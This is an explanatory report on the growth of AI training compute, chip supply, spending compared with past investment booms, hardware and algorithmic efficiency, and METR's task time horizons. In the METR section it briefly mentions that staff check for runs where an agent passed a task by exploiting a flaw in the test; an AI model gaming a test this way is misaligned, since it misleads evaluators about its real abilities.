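Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured each of these for the ten largest models at each point from 2018 onward.

| Cause | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× |
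| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× |

Because training compute is the product of the three (and utilisation), the growth factors should multiply:

1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.65

Training compute measured directly in the same study grew 4.17× a year, compared with 3.65×. The difference is mainly due to missing data, because Epoch's figures for the number of chips, the length of the run and the type of chip cover different sets of models. Among models for which it knows all three, the product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17×. Utilisation may also explain a little of the difference. It appears to have risen by about 1.1× a year, which would lift 3.65× to 4.0×, but this estimate comes from only 22 models.

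The product is further from the headline rate of 5× a year, which is for a different group, the five largest language models since 2020. Epoch AI finds that training runs in this group lengthened by about 1.4× a year, so more and faster chips must account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. If chip speed grew at 1.41× a year here too, the number of chips per run grew about 2.5× a year.

Chip speed therefore rose at the pace of Moore's law, and on a logarithmic scale it accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in the first study. The rest came from developers using more chips for longer. They can't lengthen runs indefinitely, because if a run would take more than about nine months, they would probably get better results by starting later with newer chips and methods.

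### The stock of chips and quarterly sales

The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The index also charts the power capacity of AI data centres. The table gives selected quarters from both series, with the capacity added in each quarter calculated from the totals.

| Quarter | Total capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Added in the quarter | Power capacity (GW) |
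|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Q4 2022 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Q4 2023 | 1.57 | 0.53 | 3.56 |
| Q4 2024 | 6.88 | 1.90 | 13.51 |
| Q3 2025 | 16.54 | 3.90 | 27.25 |
| Q4 2025 | 17.07 | 0.53 | 29.56 |

The almost 200-fold rise in power capacity from the first row to the last greatly exaggerates the growth, because the series counts only chips sold since the start of 2022 and leaves out those already running. The first entry can be reproduced from Epoch AI's sales records, which list about 148,000 Nvidia A100 chips for that quarter and cover only two months. At 400 watts each, these chips draw 0.059 GW, and multiplying by 2.5 for cooling and other equipment gives 0.15 GW. Chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the series only in 2024, and they supply about 25% of the new capacity in their first quarter.

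The final entry is too low. It shows 0.5 million H100-equivalents added, compared with 3.9 million the quarter before, almost certainly because Nvidia's published accounts went only as far as October 2025 at the time. If sales had held steady, the total would have passed 20 million.

The year to the third quarter of 2025 avoids both problems. Capacity grew 3.3× in that year and power grew 2.7×. Power grew more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt. This efficiency gain, about 1.25× a year, is consistent with Stanford HAI's finding that leading chips have become about ten times as efficient in a decade.

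The power figures describe what the equipment could draw, not the electricity it used. The total of 29.6 GW is close to New York state's peak demand. The chips' rated power accounts for 11.8 GW of it, and the 2.5 multiplier adds the other 17.7 GW.

The AI Index presents the 3.3× growth rate as growth in total capacity, but Epoch AI fitted it to the computing power sold each quarter. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of the finding, gives a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Each year's sales add to the total, so it would rise even if sales stopped growing, and it can keep growing quickly for some time after sales growth slows. Suppose yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units, growing 6× at first and 2.5× a year after that. The total goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5, so it grows 7×, 3.1× and 2.7×, approaching 2.5× only gradually.

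In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. The earlier figure of 3.3× is an average that includes that rush, so the lower figure does not mean that growth suddenly fell in 2026. Growth in the total stock of computing power slowed later than growth in sales. The stock grew about 4.4× in 2024 on Stanford HAI's figures, and it tripled in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Sales growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips.

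Neither series subtracts chips that have failed or gone out of use. This has little effect so far, because all the chips sold in 2022 make up less than 2% of the 2025 total. It would matter much more if the industry were growing slowly, since Epoch estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, so the largest runs have taken a rising, though still small, share of the world's computing power. The leading companies have also been acquiring chips faster than everyone else. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI discloses its data centre power each year, and Epoch AI staff convert that figure into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix, allowing for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use (*AI Chip Users Documentation*).

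### What training costs

The cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI, while the OECD puts the growth at 2.8×. The gap probably comes from the models each figure covers. Cost grows as fast as compute divided by the improvement in how much computation a dollar buys. Epoch's compute rate of 5× and cost rate of 3.5× imply that this improvement was

5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43× a year

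The OECD's growth rate for compute is lower, a little over 4×, because it goes back to 2010. Dividing 4 by 1.43 gives 2.8. On this reading, the two organisations agree on how fast computation is getting cheaper and differ only on how fast compute has grown.

The cost of buying a leading AI supercomputer has risen more slowly than either figure. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 13 months, or grew about 1.9× a year. The cost of a training run includes only the share of the machine's life that the run uses, and that share has increased as runs have lengthened. Multiplying 1.9 by the growth in run length, 1.4× to 1.5×, gives about 2.7× to 2.9×, near the OECD's figure. This is only a rough check because the samples differ, but it suggests that 3.5× is at the high end for the industry as a whole.

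AI companies spend much more on compute than their final training runs cost, because they also pay for experiments and for answering users. Using press reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on running its models.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. OpenAI started from a larger base and committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend nearly $40 billion in a full year.

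### AI and earlier building booms

Most of this money reaches the companies that build data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts, with an analysts' estimate for Microsoft, imply $755 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156 billion in the first quarter, in line with those forecasts, and projected $770 billion for the year.

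These buyers' accounts also provide a check on the chip counts. Spending by the five firms rose 1.69× in 2025, and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows about 1.49× each year. If the share spent on chips stayed the same, the computing power the firms bought would have grown 2.5×, the same rate Epoch finds in the sellers' accounts.

Economists usually compare investment booms a century apart by dividing spending by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Dollar totals are a poor measure over that span. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five firms' spending equaled 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 and will reach 2.4% in 2026. They put the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom at about 1.5%.

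A narrower measure puts AI investment lower, at about 1% of US GDP by mid-2025, half the size of the rise in information technology investment during the 1990s. Data centres alone accounted for 0.5% of GDP. These estimates come from *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It uses official US construction statistics to count data centres and chip factories, and assumes that the equipment in a data centre costs three times as much as the building.

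The figures for older booms are much less reliable. Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who puts US railway investment at 6% of GDP in the late 1800s and telecoms at 1% at its peak. Aigazine's *AI buildout set to match America's biggest infrastructure booms* repeats the 6% for railways and gives 4% for electrification in the 1920s, both from the firm Melius Research. But Aigazine elsewhere cites the bank UBS for a railway share of just over 3%. The same article puts British railways at over 4% of *global* GDP in the 1860s, which is implausible because Britain's economy was about a tenth of the world's.

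| Boom | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US railways, late 1800s | 6%, or just over 3% | Kedrosky, in Advisor Perspectives; UBS, in Aigazine |
| US electrification, 1920s | 4% | Melius Research, in Aigazine |
| US telecoms, about 2000 | 1% to 1.5% | Kedrosky, in Advisor Perspectives; Wachter and Wachter |
| US information technology, 1990s | a rise of about 2% | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| AI, 2025 | 1% to 1.2% | Aldasoro and colleagues; Wachter and Wachter |
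| AI, 2026 forecast | 2.4% | Wachter and Wachter |

AI investment in 2025 was about as large relative to the economy as telecoms investment at its peak, and in 2026 it is clearly larger. It is still smaller than railway investment on either estimate, and smaller than electrification investment if the single second-hand figure is even roughly right. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) describes the BIS's annual report as showing that AI has dwarfed the railway and internet booms. That is plausible in dollars, but these shares of GDP do not support it for railways.

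Wachter and Wachter point out that the AI percentages divide the firms' worldwide spending by US GDP alone, and that the spending includes warehouses and offices. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was ordinary business that would have continued anyway, the AI part of the 2026 forecast is about 1.9% of GDP. But leaving out xAI and several smaller data centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025, lowers the percentages. For the railways, GDP itself is uncertain, because nobody measured it in the 1880s and economists had to reconstruct it later.

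A one-year share of GDP also leaves out how long the boom lasts and how long the things it builds stay useful. Railway track can last for decades, while AI chips last three to six years. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of building a data centre. If it lasts five years, the owner must set aside about $5.7 billion a year to replace it, more than six times the operating cost. If track lasts forty years, a railway replaces only a fortieth of it each year. Spending the same share of GDP on chips therefore leaves much less lasting capacity than spending it on railway track.

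Chips can also lose much of their value while they still work. At the recent rate of improvement, computing performance equal to that of a $25,000 chip would cost about $7,600 three years later. Epoch AI finds that, at the pace of growth since 2019, older generations of Nvidia chips account for less than half of the company's total computing power about four years after their introduction. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, notes that AI hardware is too specialised to have many other buyers. If the boom ended and indebted companies had to sell their chips at the same time, they would take heavy losses.

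## Cost and performance series for earlier technologies

AI chips lose value quickly because newer ones do the same work for less money. Many earlier products also became steadily cheaper or better, and researchers have collected cost and performance records for dozens of them, from aircraft to beer. We can use these records to check whether AI is improving faster than technologies normally do.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

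Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, originally described only the growth in transistors per chip, about 41% a year. Researchers now also use the name for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time, a generalisation that *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets out:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−r × t)

Here r is the yearly rate of decline. Solar panels are a good example. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year, so r is 0.10 and the price halves roughly every seven years. Ten years after 2013, the formula gives

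0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ $0.30 a watt

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build, and his law relates cost to cumulative output, the total number of units ever made:

cost = a × x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost drops by the same percentage every time. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

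According to Epoch AI, solar capacity grew fastest from 2001 to 2010, at 1.5× a year. At that rate, capacity doubles every 1.7 years. If the price falls 10% a year, it falls about 16% per doubling, which makes w about 0.25. The 10% is an average since 1980, so this is only an illustration. Published estimates for solar panels are usually nearer 20% per doubling.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast as long as output grows exponentially. If output grows at a rate g and cost falls at a rate r, cost also follows Wright's law with exponent w = r/g. Once output stops growing, cost keeps falling at the same rate under Moore's law, but under Wright's law the decline slows because each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. If Wright's law holds for AI chips, some of their recent improvement came from the spending boom, and improvement would slow if the boom ended.

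Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A law that combined the effects of time and output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it, which suggests that the data could not separate the two effects.

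The near tie arose because output had grown roughly exponentially in nearly all 62 cases. A better test would need technologies whose production fell, but the database contains very few. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly ahead.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, prefer Moore's law for long-term progress across many designs and Wright's law for a single design made in one factory. This fits Wright's own research. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he studied better manufacturing of a fixed design. AI chips change design every year or two, so their progress may depend less on the number sold than Wright's law implies, but the evidence is too weak to be confident of this.

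### How fast dozens of technologies improved

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. They modeled Moore's law as a random walk in which the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock whose effect is permanent. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, by extending the average yearly change over the previous five years.

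The errors grew about as the model predicts. With m years of past data, the average squared error when forecasting T years ahead is roughly proportional to

T + T²/m

The T term comes from new shocks adding up, and the T²/m term comes from estimating the trend from only a few years of data. With five years of data, a typical ten-year forecast is about five times as far off (on a logarithmic scale) as a one-year forecast. At the longest horizons, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

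*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) includes measures of both cost and performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Both studies report continuous yearly rates, like r in the formula above. The table converts these to yearly factors and adds AI chips.

| Technology | What improved | Data from | Yearly factor | Source |
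|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | cost | 13 years | 2.3× | Farmer and Lafond |
| Optical telecoms | data capacity times distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 1.92× | Triulzi and Magee |
| Transistors | cost | 38 years | 1.65× | Farmer and Lafond |
| MRI scanners | resolution and speed per dollar | 1980–2006 | 1.61× | Triulzi and Magee |
| AI chips | computing performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | Epoch AI |
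| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 1.44× | Triulzi and Magee |
| Genome sequencing | DNA letters read per dollar | 1970–2004 | 1.34× | Triulzi and Magee |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 1.10× | Triulzi and Magee |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 1.07× | Triulzi and Magee |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 1.03× | Triulzi and Magee |

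AI chips would come fifth among Triulzi and Magee's 30 technologies, behind optical telecoms, wireless telecoms, MRI scanners and memory chips. This ranking is rough because the units differ. For example, a wireless network's data rate doesn't account for price. Triulzi and Magee also fitted their trends only to record-breaking results and, where a series was long enough, only to years after 1976.

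How DNA sequencing compares with computer chips depends on the period. From 1970 to 2004, sequencing improved more slowly than processor chips. In Farmer and Lafond's shorter series, its cost fell much faster than that of transistors, and the amount of DNA a dollar could sequence doubled every ten months on average. Sequencing therefore outpaced Moore's law for some years without any contribution from large AI models. Progress was uneven, with yearly fluctuations about as large as the average yearly improvement.

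Both collections over-represent technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly by data availability, then dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. Progress also stalls in technologies that do improve. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) finds 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus across eleven series. AI Impacts identified these by eye, so the exact counts are less important than the finding that plateaus are common.

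A third dataset covers almost everything in the US patent system. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted US patents into 1,757 technologies and used the centrality of each technology's patents in the citation network to estimate how fast it improves. The average estimate was 19% a year, and 82.7% of the technologies were below 25%. They estimated that 201 improve faster than computer chips. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, these are mostly based on software and algorithms.

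The estimates for software need particular caution, because almost nobody has measured its progress directly. Patent-based estimates can be far from measured rates. For electronic computation, Triulzi and Magee list a measured rate of 0.33 and a patent estimate of 1.02; for optical telecoms, they list 0.651 and 0.375. The patent method is good enough to show that most technologies improve much more slowly than chips, but its estimate for any single technology could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

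### Training compute compared with phones, solar power and genomes

These rates are all far below the growth rate of AI training compute. In its study of whether AI scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing 4× a year. It concluded that this was faster than the peak growth of three of the fastest technological expansions in recent history: mobile phone adoption (2× a year, 1980–1987), solar capacity installation (1.5×, 2001–2010) and human genome sequencing (3.3×, 2008–2015).

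The comparison is generous to the older technologies in one respect, because it uses their best years. But it sets the size of individual AI training runs against totals for whole industries. The nearest equivalent for solar power would be the size of the largest solar farms. For AI, the nearest equivalent to total solar capacity or total phone use is the computing power of all AI chips, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of this have grown 2.5× a year since 2024. That is still faster than phones or solar power at their peak, but slower than genome sequencing. (Averaged from 2022, sales of AI computing power grew 3.3× a year, the same as genome sequencing.)

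The units also differ, because computing power includes gains in chip speed while a count of phone users leaves out improvements in the phones. If chips get about 1.4× faster each year, 2.5× annual growth in computing power sold means the number of chips sold grew about 1.8× a year, slightly slower than the number of mobile phone users grew in the 1980s.

All four of Epoch's figures measure how much of something people used or installed, not how much better or cheaper it became, which is what Moore's law describes. Training compute is an input that a developer can increase simply by spending more, so its growth doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

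### The performance a dollar of AI hardware buys

The closest match to Moore's law in AI hardware is price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar buys. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total computing performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations doesn't by itself count as progress. Using data on 24 types of chip, Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. The 90% interval of 36% to 66% includes the 41% a year of Moore's law, so these data don't establish that AI chips improve faster than Moore's law.

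Three years is a short period, and progress was uneven. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became dominant. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly usually improve erratically. For a technology that improves at the rate of AI chips, their fitted line implies that growth in a typical year could be anywhere from 8% to about 100%. Both phases are therefore normal variation for such a technology, and neither is good evidence of a lasting change.

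Longer records point to the same pace. Nvidia's GB300, which it began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, or 49% better each year for nine years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) goes back to the mid-2000s and finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years while release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Subtracting one from the other gives the doublings per dollar:

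1/1.43 − 1/5.03 ≈ 0.5 a year

or one doubling every two years, exactly the pace of Moore's law. For 32-bit operations, which doubled every 1.67 years, the same calculation gives two and a half years.

These figures use the peak speed on the specification sheet, which can overstate or understate gains in practice. Memory size and bandwidth on Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a program limited by memory gains much less than the peak speed suggests. However, Epoch AI's figures for AI agents imply that each unit of peak speed supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

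The prices are uncertain as well. Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch counts what the chips cost them, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. On this basis, Epoch rates Google's TPU v6e as about 2.5 times as cost-effective as the GB300, but an outside buyer would probably get a smaller advantage. A shift in sales from Nvidia to Google would raise average cost-effectiveness even if no chip improved.

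### How much of the fivefold growth is money

Since training compute has grown 5× a year and the computation a dollar buys has grown 1.49×, spending must account for the rest:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4× a year

This 3.4× growth is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5× for training costs. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of about 2.4 (3.4 ÷ 1.4) comes from developers paying for more computing hardware at the same time.

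| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth (logarithmic scale) | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.49× | 25% | 7× |
| Longer training runs | 1.4× | 21% | 5× |
| More hardware at a time | 2.4× | 54% | 79× |
| All training compute | 5× | 100% | about 3,100× |

A developer on a fixed budget could therefore have increased training compute about sevenfold in five years, instead of 3,100-fold. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on AI scaling, uses slightly different rates to make a similar point. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems might grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and that another 2,000-fold rise would take 22 years if spending stopped growing.

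Three quarters of the growth in training compute therefore reflects how much money investors are willing to risk, not whether AI hardware is improving faster than earlier machines did. The proper comparison for that share is with railways and other building booms. The spending has also improved language models. Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of their improvement over the past decade came from increases in scale. Under Wright's law, buying more chips helps manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply, so the spending may also have contributed to the 1.49× improvement.

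### Algorithmic efficiency

The cost of an AI system depends partly on hardware and partly on how much compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. Better designs and training methods reduce the compute needed, and researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. It is the best reason to think AI is improving faster than earlier technologies, even after setting aside the growth in spending.

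The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from tests of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, its training data and its year of release, and measured algorithmic progress as the effect of the year with the other two held constant. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

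Halving every eight months means a gain of 2.8× a year. Even the slow end of the interval gives 1.8×, faster than Moore's 1.41×. Multiplying the central estimate by the improvement in hardware gives the yearly fall in the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance:

2.8 × 1.49 ≈ 4.2×

This is faster than any series in the table above, including DNA sequencing at 2.3×. It's also a fairer comparison than training compute, because it measures how much more a dollar buys.

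But the gain may depend heavily on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and other researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. Together, these made training less than 10 times as efficient. Including others from published studies, the total was still less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate they attribute to Ho and colleagues. Most of the difference came from the Transformer, whose advantage over the designs it replaced grows as models get larger. When they took this into account, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

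For the largest models, a 6,900-fold gain over eleven years averages 2.2× a year, which is somewhat less than Ho and colleagues estimated but still faster than Moore's law. For small models, a 100-fold gain over the same period averages 1.5× a year, which is hardly faster than Moore's law.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency depend partly on spending, because a developer gets the full benefit of the Transformer only by training a large model. This dependence on scale also makes forecasts less certain. A method that saves compute in a small experiment may save much more or much less at a thousand times the scale, and few researchers can afford to run the larger experiment.

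Comparing AI's combined hardware and software gains with another technology's hardware gains alone favours AI. Moore's law, for example, covers only transistor counts, although programmers also found much faster ways to solve many problems. The patent study suggests that other software has also improved quickly, but its estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI software improved faster.

### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

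Prices charged to users are another measure of the combined progress of hardware and software. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The later price was for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which matched GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

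A 280-fold fall in price over 23 months is about 19-fold a year, eight times the pace of DNA sequencing. This figure is for one level of performance on one test. The same AI Index cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, so a writer could support very different claims about the pace by choosing different tasks.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) assembled the largest set of such prices so far. It tracked the cost of running a whole test instead of the price per token. The two can change at different rates because models that reason step by step use more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer falls only by half. On tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, the study found that the price of reaching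 a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Competition can lower prices by reducing profits, even when a service costs no less to provide. To limit this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which any company can download and offer, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an algorithmic efficiency gain of about 3× a year. This is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8×, although that figure is for the compute needed to train models, not the cost of running them.

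Of all the AI figures, these prices are the most comparable to the cost series for earlier technologies, which also track the price of a fixed unit, such as a watt of solar capacity. Even a fall of 5× a year is faster than the decline in cost of any of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. The main weakness of these prices is that a test score is a less stable unit than a watt, which was the same in 1956 as in 2013. A score can become easier to reach without an equal gain in usefulness, because developers learn what the test contains and train small models to do well on it. Farmer and Lafond had the opposite problem with television sets, whose quality rose so much that their price alone understates the progress.

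The AI price series also covers only a few years, when a new industry had many easy savings to find, whereas the transistor series covers 38 years. The savings go mostly to people who are satisfied with last year's level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on difficult tests has required models that cost more to run, so a user who always wants the best model may pay little or no less than before.

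## Tests of what AI systems can do

The price of achieving a fixed test score has fallen very quickly, but this decline concerns abilities that AI systems already have. It doesn't measure how fast their abilities are growing. Growth in training compute doesn't measure that either, because a model trained with five times as much compute is not five times as capable.

### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, data or number of parameters. For language models, researchers usually measure error as the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text. Kaplan and colleagues, who derived the 6 × N × D rule, found in 2020 that the loss falls as a power of training compute:

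loss = a × C^(−0.05)

This has the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative output. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, so steady improvement requires exponentially growing compute. If compute grows 5× a year, the loss falls about 8% a year. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

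The later Chinchilla analysis added a constant to the formula to represent the part of a text that no model could predict. Its published exponents imply that the avoidable error falls about 30% for each tenfold rise in compute. That is a larger drop than the earlier formula predicted, but each further drop still requires multiplying compute.

Small falls in error can produce large gains in what a system can do. Suppose one mistake ruins a task with many steps. A system that errs on 10% of steps has an even chance of completing about 7 in a row, compared with about 14 at 5% and 27 at 2.5%. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the system has an even chance of completing. This is only an illustration, because real systems can detect and correct their mistakes, but it shows how a slowly falling error rate can accompany exponential growth in task length. Researchers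 need to test a model directly to find out what it can do.

### METR's time horizon

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and other METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To find out how long each task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete it as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent, a model with tools such as a command line, attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also check for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the test.

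METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. In its simplest form,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

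A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

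METR based its original doubling time of seven months on 170 tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged the set to 228 and retested 14 models. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row match, but this is only weak confirmation because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, the doubling time is a fifth shorter with the enlarged set of tasks. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. The two columns also cover slightly different sets of models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

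METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. That is growth of about 10× a year, compared with 3.3× for a seven-month doubling time. (Some news reports give four months as the original figure. This matches METR's rate since 2023, not the seven months in the 2025 paper.)

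Progress was faster than at least one informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If a working week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the higher figure in her forecast, though on a different set of tasks.

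### How reliable the horizons are

The estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. By then the models could do most of the tasks, so few were left that could distinguish between strong models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The human times were also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

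The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but an error that affects all tasks about equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, the human times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

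Nguyen and Fithian found a problem that does affect the slope. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a small improvement can move a model's horizon across that whole range. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Much of that tenfold gain may reflect only a small improvement, which would make growth since 2024 look faster than it was.

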